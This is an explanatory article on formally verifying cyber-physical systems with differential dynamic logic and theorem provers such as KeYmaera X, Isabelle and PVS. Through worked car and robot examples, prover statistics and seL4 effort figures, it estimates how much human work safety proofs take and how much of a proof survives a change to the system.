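# What machine-checked proofs of cyber-physical systems teach about the cost of proof in AI safety cases

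## What does a machine-checked safety proof of a physical system consist of?

A cyber-physical system is a machine in which software controls something that moves or changes physically, such as a car, train, aircraft, robot or power plant. The software works in steps, reading its sensors, computing and sending a command, while the physical part changes continuously. A car keeps moving between commands, so whether a command is safe depends on where the car will be when the software can next act. Engineers model such machines as hybrid systems, which combine discrete control decisions with continuous motion that follows differential equations.

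A single failed test can show that a physical system is unsafe, but showing that it is safe is much harder because most such systems have infinitely many possible states, which no finite set of tests can cover, as Platzer points out in *Dynamic Logics of Dynamical Systems* (2012). For about two decades, researchers have therefore been writing safety proofs in interactive theorem provers, programs that check every step of a proof and let a person guide the search for it. Platzer's *Hybrid dynamical systems logic and its refinements* (2025) lists applications including the US aviation authority's collision avoidance system ACAS X, train control, and obstacle avoidance for ground robots. People who propose "guaranteed safe AI" want something similar for AI systems.

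### Writing the machine down as a program

The longest series of published case studies uses differential dynamic logic (dL), which the prover KeYmaera X implements. A model in dL is a hybrid program, which reads much like ordinary code except that some statements can have more than one outcome and one kind of statement is a differential equation.

| Part | Written | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment | `x := e` | x takes the value of e, instantly |
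| Arbitrary assignment | `x := *` | x takes any real value at all |
| Test | `?Q` | the run continues if Q is true and otherwise drops out |
| Differential equation | `x' = f(x) & Q` | x changes at rate f(x) for any length of time, as long as the domain constraint Q stays true |
| Choice | `a ∪ b` | either a or b runs |
| Sequence | `a; b` | a runs, then b |
| Repetition | `(a)*` | a runs any number of times, including zero |

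A test removes runs from the model rather than representing an action by the machine, so `v := *; ?(v > 0)` means "v becomes some positive number". The theorem doesn't cover the runs that the test removed.

The model deliberately allows the car ahead to either brake or accelerate, because nobody knows which it will do. It also leaves the controller's choices loose, so that one proof can cover many controllers. The modeller writes a control envelope, which describes all the control choices that the proof will show to be safe, and a concrete controller may pick any of them.

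A safety theorem has this form:

```
initial conditions  →  [hybrid program] safe
```

The square brackets mean "after every run of". (Angle brackets mean "after at least one run of", and people use them to claim that a machine can reach its goal.) The formula concerns only the ends of runs, but in a model of the usual kind every moment of a trip is the end of some run, because a repetition can stop after any number of rounds and a differential equation after any length of time. The formula therefore also covers a crash halfway through the trip.

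### A proof about one car

Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, introduce dL with an example they call cartoonishly simple. A car at position p on a line has to keep p positive, as if there were a wall at zero. Its controller sets the velocity v with immediate effect and runs at least once every T seconds.

```
ctrl   =  v := *;  ?(p + T·v > 0)
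plant  =  t := 0;  p' = v, t' = 1  &  t ≤ T

T > 0 and p > 0  →  [(ctrl; plant)*]  p > 0
```

The `ctrl` line is the control envelope. It allows any velocity that would leave the car at a positive position even if held for the full T seconds. The `plant` line models the physics. It sets a clock t to zero, then lets the position change at rate v while the clock runs, for at most T seconds. The theorem at the bottom covers any number of rounds of control followed by motion.

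Suppose p = 10 m and T = 0.5 s. The test becomes 10 + 0.5v > 0, so v must exceed −20 m/s. There is no upper limit, since driving away from the wall is always safe. If the controller picks −15 m/s and its next turn comes as late as the model permits, the car covers 7.5 m and is then 2.5 m from the wall. The test is now 2.5 + 0.5v > 0, so v must exceed −5 m/s and the controller can't keep its old velocity. If it picks −4 m/s, the car ends the round at 0.5 m and the limit tightens to −1 m/s. Over further rounds, the car can get arbitrarily close to the wall but never reaches it.

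The controller might also run early, say after 0.2 s, with the car at 7 m. The limit is then −14 m/s, so −15 m/s is no longer allowed. The next run could be a full half second later, and at −15 m/s the car would by then be half a metre past the wall.

Working through rounds like this never finishes, because the theorem covers all of them. The way out is a loop invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every round preserves. For this car the invariant is T > 0 and p > 0, and choosing it leaves three goals to prove:

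- **It holds at the start.** The initial conditions are T > 0 and p > 0, which is the invariant word for word.
- **It implies safety.** If T > 0 and p > 0, then p > 0.
- **Each round preserves it.** If T > 0 and p > 0 before `ctrl; plant`, then both still hold after every run of `ctrl; plant`.

Only the preservation goal takes any work. Nothing in the program changes T, so T > 0 survives automatically and the question is whether p stays positive. dL has axioms that take a program apart statement by statement. The axiom for sequences separates the controller from the motion. The arbitrary assignment to v turns into "for all v", and the test turns into an extra assumption, p + T·v > 0. The velocity stays constant during the motion, so the differential equation has an easy solution: after s seconds the car is at p + s·v. An axiom puts that solution in place of the equation, for every s from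 0 up to T. What remains is this:

```
for all real p, v, s, T:
  if T > 0, p > 0, p + T·v > 0 and 0 ≤ s ≤ T,
  then p + s·v > 0
```

The program has gone, and so have the derivatives. This is a question about real numbers, and a bit of algebra answers it:

```
p + s·v  =  (1 − s/T)·p  +  (s/T)·(p + T·v)
```

The right-hand side is a weighted average of the position at the start of the round and the position after a full T seconds. Both are positive by assumption, so their average is positive too, which completes the proof. (With the numbers above and s = 0.2, the average is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2.5 = 7 metres, as before.)

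In practice nobody has to spot the identity, because KeYmaera X passes the statement to an outside solver such as Mathematica or Z3. Statements built from addition, multiplication, comparisons and "for all" or "there exists" over the real numbers are decidable, which means an algorithm can settle any of them. But the running time grows doubly exponentially, and Mitsch and Platzer (2017) warn in *The KeYmaera X Proof IDE* that decidable questions can still be intractable on a computer.

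Their worked example includes a choice, unlike the car. A person on an upward-moving escalator starts on step 2 or higher and may step down by one whenever she is above step 1. She must never drop below step 0. The invariant is x > 0, where x is her position. The preservation goal splits into two cases because both options must preserve the invariant. Stepping down preserves it because x > 1 gives x − 1 > 0, and riding up preserves it because x doesn't decrease. KeYmaera X finds the proof automatically once somebody has written the invariant into the model.

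The differential equations in both examples have simple solutions to substitute, but those for real machines usually don't. For those, dL works with rates of change directly. If a quantity starts at zero and its rate of change is always zero along the motion, it stays at zero. In *Embedding Differential Dynamic Logic in PVS*, Slagel, Muñoz and colleagues (2024) model a turning aircraft by x' = −y and y' = x. The rate of change of x² + y² is 2x·(−y) + 2y·x, which is zero everywhere. This proves, without solving for x and y in terms of sines and cosines, that an aircraft that starts on a circle of radius c around the origin stays on it while it turns.

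The car example was also simple because the safety condition could serve as its own invariant. A car that needs distance to brake can become unable to stop in time well before it hits anything, so it needs a stronger invariant. If it has to stop before position m and can brake at rate b, a suitable condition is v² ≤ 2b(m − x), which holds exactly when the stopping distance is no greater than the distance left. Much of the human work goes into finding such conditions.

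### Any duration, any parameter values

The theorem about the car contains no numbers, so it holds for a reaction time of half a second or an hour, and for a car that starts a centimetre or a light year from the wall. It also sets no limit on trip length, because the invariant argument works for any number of rounds.

Simulation establishes much less than a proof, because each simulation covers only one run, from one starting state with one set of parameters. Reachability analysis, the main rival to theorem proving for these systems, starts from a whole set of initial states and computes a region that must contain every state the system can reach within a time limit. One popular method encloses the motion in a Taylor model, a polynomial plus an interval that bounds the error. For the car, an engineer might fix T at 0.5 s, let the starting position range from 10 to 12 m, and compute a region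 containing every state the car can reach in 60 seconds. The result is rigorous, but only for those 60 seconds. Prebet and colleagues count the lack of a time limit among dL's major advantages over many reachability tools. In their main case study, a car on a highway lane with another car ahead or behind, the guarantee holds for a trip of any length, and reaction time and braking power may vary within bounds during the drive.

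With reachability tools, nobody has to supply a loop invariant, but the tools tend to involve more unverified code. *Chemical Case Studies in KeYmaera X* (2022) notes that their trusted base, meaning everything that has to be right for the answer to count, is typically larger than a theorem prover's. When Qian and Platzer (2026) built a checker for Taylor-model results in *Proof Checking Continuous Reachability*, they found soundness bugs in two existing implementations. Their checker turns a tool's output into a dL proof, so the fast numerical code can do the searching without anybody having to trust it.

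The theorem covers only the model, and no real car changes its velocity instantly. Connecting the model to an actual machine takes further work, such as a runtime monitor that checks whether the machine's behaviour still fits the model.

### Why no algorithm finds every proof

The car's proof was almost entirely mechanical, but no program can prove every safe system safe. Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues (1995) showed in *What's decidable about hybrid automata?* that this limit applies even to simple machines. A timed automaton is a finite-state machine with some clocks attached. If it also has one stopwatch, a clock that can pause, no algorithm can decide, for every machine of this kind, whether it can reach a given state.

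In general, no program can eventually confirm every safe system either, even if it is allowed to run forever on the unsafe ones. According to Platzer, verification for even very simple classes of hybrid systems is neither semidecidable nor co-semidecidable, which means that no procedure is sure to eventually confirm every true claim or to eventually refute every false one. *Complete Robust Hybrid Systems Reachability* (Abou El Wafa and Platzer, 2026) restates the known result that every sound and effective proof system for dL leaves some valid formulas without a proof.

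Some positive results help locate the difficulty. Every valid dL formula follows from facts about differential equations alone, so the interplay between software and physics adds no incompleteness of its own. dL can also decide whether a proposed invariant of a polynomial differential equation really is one, so checking an invariant is much closer to mechanical than finding one. Abou El Wafa and Platzer add a fragment of dL in which every true statement has a proof. It excludes claims that an arbitrarily small change in a variable can make false, such as −x² ≥ x², which is true only at x = 0. But their theorem concerns claims that some run reaches a goal, and a safety theorem must show that every run stays safe.

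These are worst-case results, and everyday models are often easier to verify. As a rough indication, in the theorem-proving category of a 2026 verification competition, KeYmaera X proved 50 of 61 small design examples with no human input and 60 with proof scripts written by people (Mitsch, Jin and colleagues, 2026, *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*). Of eight larger case studies about trains, aircraft and robots, it proved five without help and all eight with scripts.

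### The main provers

KeYmaera X, a prover built specifically for dL, takes the logic's axioms as given and derives everything else from them inside a trusted core of only a few thousand lines of code. Proof search happens outside the core, so a bug in the search can waste time but can't produce a false theorem. Other researchers have checked the soundness of dL itself in the general-purpose provers Isabelle/HOL and Rocq (formerly Coq). Arithmetic is the least secure part, because users take the answers from Mathematica and Z3 on trust. Verified replacements exist but are still slower on polynomials of high degree.

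Isabelle/HOL, by contrast, is a general-purpose prover in which people have built up the mathematics, including calculus, from first principles. In *Scalable Automated Verification for Cyber-Physical Systems in Isabelle/HOL*, Huerta y Munive, Foster and colleagues (2024) present IsaVODEs, a framework built on it. They point out that Isabelle has had sines, cosines and exponentials for many years, while KeYmaera X needed an extension to get them. Their opening example, two aircraft avoiding each other, has sines and cosines in its differential equations. HHL Prover, a separate tool in Isabelle, proved 49 of the 61 competition examples after its developers had adapted some of them to its logic.

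PVS is another general-purpose prover, and NASA maintains a library for it with over 38,000 proved lemmas. Slagel and colleagues rebuilt dL inside PVS and proved each of its rules as a lemma, so a user can write dL-style proofs without having to assume the rules are sound. The embedding can also express theorems that dL alone can't, such as one about an unknown but finite number of aircraft or about a whole class of hybrid programs.

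Rocq is a similar kind of prover to Isabelle. *Formal Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems using Theorem Proving* (2020) lists Rocq, HOL4 and HOL Light among the provers that people have used on cyber-physical systems.

Event-B differs from all of these in that the modeller starts with a very abstract machine and adds detail in steps. Each step generates proof obligations to show that the more detailed machine still fits the abstract one. Kobayashi, Bondu and Ishikawa (2024), in *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement*, did this for a car that has to stop at a target on the hard shoulder. Their most abstract machine has only a position, a speed and the conditions on them. The next one splits the controller into a black-box AI controller, a simple safe controller and a switch between the two, and the last one specifies the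 braking manoeuvre. The model represents motion as limits on how far the car can travel in one control cycle, where a dL model would use a differential equation. *An Event-B Based Generic Framework for Hybrid Systems Formal Modelling* offers patterns for continuous behaviour that are proved once and then filled in for a particular system.

### Where the theorem fits in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It makes claims, such as "this car will not hit the wall in this car park", and supports them with evidence such as test results, measurements, inspection records and proofs. The argument connects the two, usually by breaking a large claim into smaller ones until some piece of evidence can support each. Platzer suggests that proofs can serve as readable evidence for certification. The theorem about the car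 would support one of the smaller claims, that every controller inside the envelope keeps p positive in the model. Other claims in the same safety case, such as that the position sensor is accurate and that the software runs every half second, would have to be checked by measurement.

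## Which parts of a proof need people, and how much work is it?

Proving that the car would not hit the wall took very little human work. For a real machine, people have to build a larger model, decide what "safe" means, find invariants that the motion preserves, and often rewrite the arithmetic before a solver can handle it. Researchers have published counts for some of this work, mostly for the part done inside the prover.

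### Choosing the property and the model

No controller can guarantee that a robot driving among people never collides with anything, because somebody can always walk into a parked robot. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2017) therefore proves several more carefully defined properties. Static safety means that the robot never hits a stationary obstacle. Passive safety allows for moving obstacles and means that the robot is at a standstill in any collision. A robot with passive safety may still stop right in front of a vehicle that has no room left to brake, so passive friendly safety also requires the robot to leave enough room. Passive orientation safety is for robots that can't see all around them, and it makes an obstacle responsible for running into the robot from behind.

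Each property requires its own minimum distance, so the choice of property affects how fast the robot may drive down a corridor. A prover can't make that choice, and a proof of the wrong property looks just as good as a proof of the right one.

*A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2019) leaves obstacles out of its safety theorem. The robot follows a path of straight lines and arcs from one waypoint to the next, and the theorem says that whenever it is within a set distance of the waypoint, it obeys the speed limits there. Whoever picks the waypoints is responsible for avoiding collisions. Because a robot that never moves would also count as safe, the paper also proves a liveness theorem, which says that the robot can reach the waypoint.

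Decisions about the model can make the proof easier or harder. Bohrer and colleagues put the robot at the origin and let the waypoint move towards it, which leaves fewer variables. They also let the robot exceed the speed limit on the way, as long as it can slow down before it reaches the waypoint. That rule allows faster driving than a limit that always applies, but it made the proof harder. None of the counts below includes the time people spent on decisions like these.

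### An invariant for a car that has to stop

Suppose a car must not pass a line at position m. It can brake at rate b or accelerate at rate A, and its controller runs at least once every T seconds. This is a cut-down version of the straight-line robot that Mitsch and colleagues model:

```
ctrl   =  a := −b
          ∪  (?(v = 0); a := 0)
          ∪  (?(guard); a := A)
plant  =  t := 0;  x' = v, v' = a, t' = 1  &  t ≤ T and v ≥ 0
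```

The controller may always brake, may keep the car still if it is already stationary, and may accelerate if a guard condition is true. The constraint v ≥ 0 is there because braking doesn't make a car reverse. The modeller still has to work out the guard, and the prover needs an invariant.

The safety condition itself, x ≤ m, doesn't work as an invariant. A car doing 30 m/s that can brake at 6 m/s² needs 75 m to stop. If it is 10 m before the line, x ≤ m is true, but after half a second of full braking the car has covered 14.25 m and is over the line. A sensible controller would never have let the car get into that position, but the preservation goal covers every state that the invariant allows, including this one.

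A better invariant has to mention speed. Braking from speed v takes v/b seconds at an average speed of v/2, so the car covers v²/2b. That gives the condition from the previous section, in a slightly different form:

```
v ≥ 0  and  x + v²/2b ≤ m
```

The left-hand side of the inequality is the point where the car would come to rest if it braked from now on. Safety follows immediately, because v²/2b is never negative and so x can't exceed m. For preservation, consider how fast the stopping point moves:

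- While the car brakes, the rate is v + 2v·(−b)/2b, which is zero. The stopping point stays where it is.
- While the car stands still, nothing changes.
- While the car accelerates, the rate is v + v·A/b, so the stopping point moves forward, and faster than the car does.

Acceleration is therefore the only choice that needs a guard. After a full cycle of it the car has moved vT + AT²/2 and its speed is v + AT. The guard has to check that the car could still stop from there:

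```
x + vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/2b  ≤  m
```

Multiplying out the square and collecting terms gives the form in which Mitsch and colleagues state it:

```
m − x  ≥  v²/2b + (A/b + 1)·(A·T²/2 + T·v)
```

If A = 2 m/s², b = 6 m/s², T = 0.5 s and v = 20 m/s, the stopping distance is 33.3 m and the second term adds 13.7 m, so the car may accelerate only if it has at least 47.0 m left. Accelerating for one cycle takes the car 10.25 m and brings it to 21 m/s, and stopping from that speed takes another 36.75 m, which also gives a total of 47.0 m. With 40 m left, the invariant still holds, but the car has to brake, because accelerating for one more cycle would leave it 29.75 m when it needs 36.75 m to stop.

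The guard checks only the end of a full cycle. This is enough because the stopping point moves steadily forward during acceleration, so the end of the cycle is the worst case.

All this is school physics, and roboticists knew the first part of it long before anyone proved it in KeYmaera X. Mitsch and colleagues point out that their invariant for stationary obstacles matches a condition from a 1997 paper on robot navigation, which assumed that the controller reacts instantly. They identified the extra margin for reaction time, 13.7 m in the example, by working through the proof. If the obstacle can approach at up to 1.5 m/s, the condition for passive safety adds 5 m for the distance it can cover while the robot brakes and another metre for the control cycle, bringing the total to 53.0 m.

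The invariants for the waypoint robot are less obvious. One natural candidate was that the robot can brake to the speed limit before it reaches the waypoint. On a curve, the inside of the path is shorter than the outside, so the required distance includes a correction factor between 1 and 4. Even with the correction, the motion doesn't preserve this condition, and Bohrer and colleagues had to generalise the condition by hand. In their experience, KeYmaera X helps to prove invariants, but finding them takes human ingenuity.

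### Measures of progress

An invariant describes what stays the same, so it can't show that a robot arrives anywhere. A liveness proof needs a quantity that keeps changing in the right direction. For a robot on a straight line, Mitsch and colleagues use the claim that n more control cycles at the current speed would bring it into the goal region. Suppose the region begins 9.5 m ahead and the robot drives at 2 m/s with half-second cycles. Ten cycles cover 10 m, so n = 10 is enough. One cycle later, the region is 8.5 m away and n = 9 is enough. The proof has to show that n can always drop by 1 in this way.

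Bohrer and colleagues needed several such measures for one theorem. While the robot is too slow or too fast, it accelerates or brakes, and the gap between its speed and the nearer limit shrinks. Once its speed is within the limits, it holds that speed, and the squared distance to the goal shrinks. Somebody had to think of splitting the journey up this way. Progress claims can also be hard to prove in small examples. Of the 61 small design examples in the 2026 theorem-proving competition, the only one that KeYmaera X couldn't prove even with a script is a progress claim.

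### Arithmetic that the solver can finish

Even with the right invariant, the remaining statement about real numbers can be too hard for the solver in practice, so people look for ways to make it smaller.

*A Retrospective on Developing Hybrid System Provers in the KeYmaera Family* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2020) gives an example of how a prover can enlarge the arithmetic left to prove. Suppose x = y, and a program adds 1 to x, doubles the result and subtracts 2. The claim to prove is that x ends up equal to twice y. KeYmaera X substitutes the assignments into one another and is left with 2(x + 1) − 2 = 2y, which has two variables. An older prover, KeYmaeraD, gives each intermediate value a new name and its own equation, so the same problem has five variables. The difference hardly matters in an example this small, but in larger proofs a single superfluous formula can be the difference between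 getting an answer within a second and getting none within a day.

A person who knows the system can often see which assumptions are irrelevant to a goal and remove them, or spot a variable to eliminate. This requires less understanding of the machine and more understanding of the solver than finding an invariant does, and it can take many clicks.

### What the published counts measure

Users can prove a theorem in KeYmaera X by clicking through the proof or by writing a script of tactics. A tactic is a small program that carries out many proof steps, each of which the prover still checks. The table shows counts from the waypoint study and six of the ground-robot theorems. Both sets of timings are for rerunning the finished proofs on a 2.4 GHz Intel i7 with 16 GB of memory.

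| Theorem | Human input | Automated steps | Time to rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waypoint robot: safety | 279 interactions | 53,883 | 23 s |
| Waypoint robot: liveness | 589 interactions | 225,607 | 73 s |
| Ground robot: static safety | 12 lines of script | 30,355 | 89 s |
| Ground robot: passive safety | 12 lines | 51,956 | 268 s |
| Ground robot: passive friendly safety | 45 lines | 68,620 | 407 s |
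| Ground robot: passive orientation safety | 15 lines | 173,989 | 1,006 s |
| Ground robot: reaching a waypoint | 32 lines | 46,530 | 125 s |
| Ground robot: crossing an intersection | 234 lines | 61,878 | 182 s |

In the waypoint study, the prover carried out about 190 steps for every interaction in the safety proof and about 380 in the liveness proof. Prover steps and interactions aren't comparable units, so these ratios don't mean that people did less than one per cent of the work. An interaction that supplies the loop invariant counts the same as one that simplifies a formula. According to Bohrer and colleagues, most interactions were simplifications to help the automation, while user insight went mainly into invariants and progress functions. The safety proof therefore needed far fewer ideas than its 279 interactions, and the interaction count doesn't show how long any idea took.

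Mitsch and colleagues measure manual effort in the ground-robot study by script length, which leaves out failed attempts. Script length also drops when people have done something similar before. The ground-robot scripts share most of their structure, so the second 12-line script probably took less work than the first. The same group had also proved all the theorems in an earlier prover and published a first version of the safety analysis in 2013. Some of the scripts may be short because the group already knew the invariants.

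Automated steps measure the prover's work, and the ratio of steps to human input varies widely between proofs. The passive orientation safety proof took 15 lines of script and nearly 174,000 steps, or roughly 11,600 steps per line. The intersection proof, by the same group using the same tool, took 234 lines and about 62,000 steps, or roughly 260 per line. Steps don't predict running time either. The waypoint liveness proof has more steps than the orientation proof but reruns in about a fourteenth of the time. Most of the difference probably comes from arithmetic, since the outside solver that handles it accounts for 934 of the orientation proof's 1,006 seconds.

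The amount of reasoning in a proof step varies between tools. Mitsch and Platzer compare three provers that share a logic but no code. KeYmaera 3, the oldest, applies its rule for invariants of differential equations in a single step, using 2,413 lines of Java and Scala. KeYmaera X builds the same reasoning from several small axioms, so it takes more steps. In large proofs, a single step in KeYmaera 3 could take an hour. The order of reasoning also affects the count, and some proofs save millions of steps by simplifying a formula from the inside out. A high step count may therefore mean a hard theorem, a prover with very small steps or an inefficient proof.

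The choice of prover also changes how much a person has to type. In a loop proof, KeYmaeraD drops any fact that the user hasn't put into the invariant, even one that can't change, such as b > 0. KeYmaera X usually keeps those facts automatically. The same proof can therefore need a longer invariant in KeYmaeraD, even though it requires no more insight.

### How much runs without hints

The annual competition for hybrid-systems theorem provers comes at the question from another direction, by running the same problems with different amounts of help. Besides the small examples and case studies from the previous section, it includes 141 problems about nonlinear differential equations, with no controller involved. Mitsch and colleagues list these results for KeYmaera X in their competition report:

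| Help given | Proved in 2025 | Proved in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59 of 141 | 85 of 141 |
| Invariants and similar hints | 96 | 56 |
| Full proof scripts | 107 | 101 |

The effect of hints is clearest in the 2025 column, where they raised the total from 59 to 96 and complete scripts added only 11 more. So for this kind of problem, much of what a person contributes is the invariant. The drop to 56 in 2026 came from a change to the command-line interface, not from the mathematics. The prover no longer tries full automation when the user's own tactic fails.

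The number of problems proved fully automatically rose from 59 to 85 in one year, but the number of case studies proved this way stayed at five of eight. According to the report, the improvements have not yet helped there. A little more computing time is unlikely to help, because every automatic success took at most 4.1 seconds and the limit was 300 seconds per case study.

Results for HHLPy, a prover whose users must write both the invariants and the rules for proving them, also suggest that invariants are the bottleneck. HHLPy proved 103 of the 141 nonlinear problems, and its developers hadn't found a suitable invariant for most of the rest. They also verified a water tank whose controller opens and closes a valve. No single invariant worked for the tank's differential equation, so they split the motion into three modes, one for each rate at which the level rises or falls, and wrote invariants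 for each. HHLPy then generated more than 690 proof obligations, and its solvers proved all of them without help. Together, these prove that the level always stays between 190 and 1,100.

These success rates overstate how much of the whole job is automatic. Every competition problem comes with a finished model and a property that somebody has already chosen. For the car, a finished model would include the guard, which took as much thought as the invariant. The case studies have also stayed the same since 2019, so developers have had years to tune their provers on them.

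The competition provides little evidence about effort in general-purpose provers. Its figure for HHL Prover in Isabelle measures how many problems were solved, not how much work they took.

### Person-years, and the seL4 kernel

Figures for how long it takes to prove something about a hybrid system are rare. Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2026) give one, which they call anecdotal, in *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games*. A human expert took three days to prove that a nuclear plant's coolant system can absorb enough heat by a deadline without discharging too much coolant. A language model later proved the same theorem, along with four others that KeYmaera X's own automation couldn't. The three days cover one expert's proof about one finished model, so it would be unwise to scale the figure up to a whole vehicle.

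Software verification has better records of how much work proofs take. The best-known case is seL4, a small kernel (the part of an operating system that controls everything else). Its developers proved in Isabelle that the C code meets an abstract specification. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, reports that the proof has 200,000 lines of script for 7,500 lines of verified C, and that the total effort was about 25 person-years, including design, documentation and programming.

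One measure of this effort is the verification burden ratio, the effort of proving a program correct divided by the effort of writing it. People often put it at five for seL4, from 20 person-years of proof and 4 of programming. Of the 20 person-years, about 9 went into languages, tools and libraries that other projects could reuse, and 11 went into the proof of seL4 itself. The 4 person-years are an estimate from a program that predicts effort from the amount of code. The developers recorded about 2.2 person-years for the kernel, including a prototype in Haskell. They expected that verifying a second, similar kernel would take 6 person-years.

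| What counts as proof | What counts as programming | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Everything: 20 person-years | Estimate from code size: 4 | 5 |
| Everything: 20 | Recorded effort: 2.2 | 9 |
| seL4-specific proof: 11 | Recorded effort: 2.2 | 5 |
| Forecast for a similar kernel: 6 | About 2 | 3 |

The popular figure of five happens to agree with the third row, which is probably the fairest measure of the work this proof took once the tools existed. For a team starting without tools, nine is closer. Counting lines would give a ratio of about 27, which is another reason not to use script length to estimate time.

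In seL4, too, invariants took most of the work, though they concern memory and data structures instead of stopping distances. The developers connected the specification to the C code in two refinement steps. Each step proved that the more abstract version can do everything the more detailed version can do. The step from the abstract specification to an executable one took 8 of the 11 person-years spent on the seL4-specific proof, and 80 per cent of that, about 6.4 person-years, went into establishing invariants.

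Some of the proof effort was design work. The first refinement step led to about 300 changes in the abstract specification and 200 in the executable one, and roughly half of these fixed bugs in the design or its algorithms. A careful team without a prover would have had to find those bugs some other way, and the ratio does not account for that effort.

For a robot or a car, it isn't clear what to divide the proof effort by. Bohrer and colleagues wrote about 1,100 lines of C++ for the plans and controllers in their simulation, but their theorems are about a model that covers many possible controllers, including both of the steering controllers they tried. The proof effort per controller therefore falls as more controllers share the proof.

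## How much of a proof survives a change to the system?

How much of a proof engineers can keep after changing a machine depends mainly on what they changed. They may fit different brakes, rewrite the steering code or use the machine somewhere new long after its proof is finished. Bohrer and colleagues consider it impractical to verify control code again after every change, so they designed their waypoint proof for reuse.

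### New brakes or a new controller

In the theorem about the stopping car, the braking rate is a symbol b with no fixed value. With b = 6 m/s² and a speed of 20 m/s, the car needed 47.0 m of free road before it could accelerate. With weaker brakes that manage only 4 m/s², the same formula gives 65.4 m, of which 50 m is stopping distance. This change needs no new proof, because the theorem already covers every positive b. Bohrer and colleagues similarly treat their robot model as a template. For a new robot of the same general type, an engineer can often fill in different delays and tolerances and generate a new runtime monitor from the old proof.

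A symbolic constant doesn't cover brakes that fade during a long descent, because b stays fixed for the whole trip. The highway model by Prebet and colleagues uses two symbols instead, one for the braking that the car can always achieve and one for the hardest braking that is physically possible. The actual braking may vary between the two, so the proof covers fading brakes, but only because the modellers anticipated them.

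A proof about a control envelope can still hold when the controller changes. The theorem about the stopping car covers any program that accelerates only when the guard is true, so a team can replace one such program with another without changing the proof. If a runtime monitor checks every command, the team doesn't even have to prove that the new program respects the guard. If the new controller needs to accelerate harder than the envelope permits, the team needs a larger envelope and a new proof that the invariant still holds.

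Whether a proof can be reused also depends on the property it proves. Collision-avoidance theorems tend to contain restrictive assumptions about how many obstacles there are and how they move, which is partly why Bohrer and colleagues proved waypoint following instead. Their theorem still holds on a busier street, although the planner's job is harder there.

### Lemmas and delayed definitions

When a change does affect the model, people try to redo only the parts of the proof that depend on what changed. They therefore split proofs into lemmas, smaller theorems that are proved separately and then used in larger proofs. *Implicit and Explicit Proof Management in KeYmaera X* (Mitsch, 2021) illustrates this with a toy system. A number x starts at 2. The controller doubles x if it isn't negative, and then x decays towards zero for a while. The claim is that x never becomes negative.

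```
A(x)  means  x = 2
S(x)  means  x ≥ 0
ctrl  =  if S(x) then x := 2x
ode   =  x' = −x

A(x)  →  [(ctrl; ode)*]  S(x)
```

The proof goes like this:

1. The user applies the loop rule with S(x) as the invariant. Two of the three resulting goals are easy: x = 2 implies x ≥ 0, and S(x) implies itself. The remaining goal is S(x) → [ctrl; ode] S(x).
2. The user separates `ctrl` from `ode` and expands the definition of `ctrl`, leaving `ode` as a name. The "if" splits the goal into two branches.
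3. On the first branch, S(x) is true and the controller doubles x, which keeps S(x) true. That leaves S(x) → [ode] S(x). The user has already proved the lemma x ≥ 0 → [x' = −x] x ≥ 0. KeYmaera X replaces S(x) and `ode` with their definitions, after which the goal and the lemma match exactly.
4. On the second branch, the program tests that S(x) is false although the proof assumes that it is true, so no run gets through. A second lemma, S(x) → [?¬S(x)] P(x), covers this situation. P has no definition. The user tells KeYmaera X to put the rest of the program and its safety condition in place of P(x), and the lemma then fits.

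The last two steps use uniform substitutions, which replace every occurrence of a symbol with the same formula or program. KeYmaera X's trusted core can apply them to a whole proof at once, and a correct proof remains correct afterwards.

Replacing a symbol everywhere is inconvenient during a proof, because expanding `ctrl` on one branch would expand it on every other branch, even where the short name is easier to read. KeYmaera X avoids this by storing each proof step separately and delaying the substitutions, so the user can see `ctrl` expanded on one branch and as a name on another. Once all the steps are finished, it applies the collected substitutions, joins the steps and has the core check the result.

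Suppose an engineer changes the controller so that it triples x instead of doubling it. Both lemmas still hold because neither involves doubling. Somebody has to redo the steps between them, but the only new fact those steps need is that tripling a non-negative number leaves it non-negative. A different decay equation would invalidate the first lemma but not the second.

Delayed substitution also lets people start a proof before they have made up their minds. In another of Mitsch's examples, x starts at 2, every round replaces it with 1 + (x − 1)/2, and it has to stay at or above −1. The user runs the loop rule with an undefined invariant J(x) and finds out what J has to satisfy:

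- J(2) is true.
- If J(x) is true, then so is J(1 + (x − 1)/2).
- If J(x) is true, then x ≥ −1.

The condition x ≥ 1 satisfies all three, as does x ≥ y for any y from −1 to 1. The user can try another invariant by changing one definition and keeping the proof steps.

A model can also contain a placeholder for forgotten assumptions. If a program divides by y² and nobody has ruled out y = 0, the user can fill in y ≠ 0 when the problem turns up late in the proof. This works as long as the program never changes y, because otherwise y might become 0 later.

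### Scripts that run again

A tactic script can be rerun on an edited model, but edits break some scripts more easily than others. *Bellerophon* (Fulton, Mitsch and colleagues, 2017) shows two ways to break down a controller that has two options. The explicit script names every step and then lists one tactic for each branch. The other script uses a single command, `unfold`, which applies routine steps until it reaches a loop or a differential equation. If an engineer adds a third option, the explicit script has one branch too few, while `unfold` produces a third goal that somebody must prove.

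A small change in wording can also require many edits to a script. The 2026 competition report by Mitsch and colleagues prints two proofs of the same small example, in which a car has a maximum acceleration of 5. One proof consists of the word `auto`. The other quotes the formula that each step applies to, and most of those formulas contain the 5. Changing the maximum to 6 would probably mean editing most of the second script, even though the argument would be the same.

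HHLPy, the prover whose users write their own invariants, stores each proof hint next to its invariant so that small edits to the program don't separate them. Mitsch, Passmore and Platzer (2014), in *Collaborative Verification-Driven Engineering of Hybrid Systems*, recommend keeping the strategy that produced a proof along with the proof. A team can then replay the strategy after a change to check whether the old arithmetic still holds.

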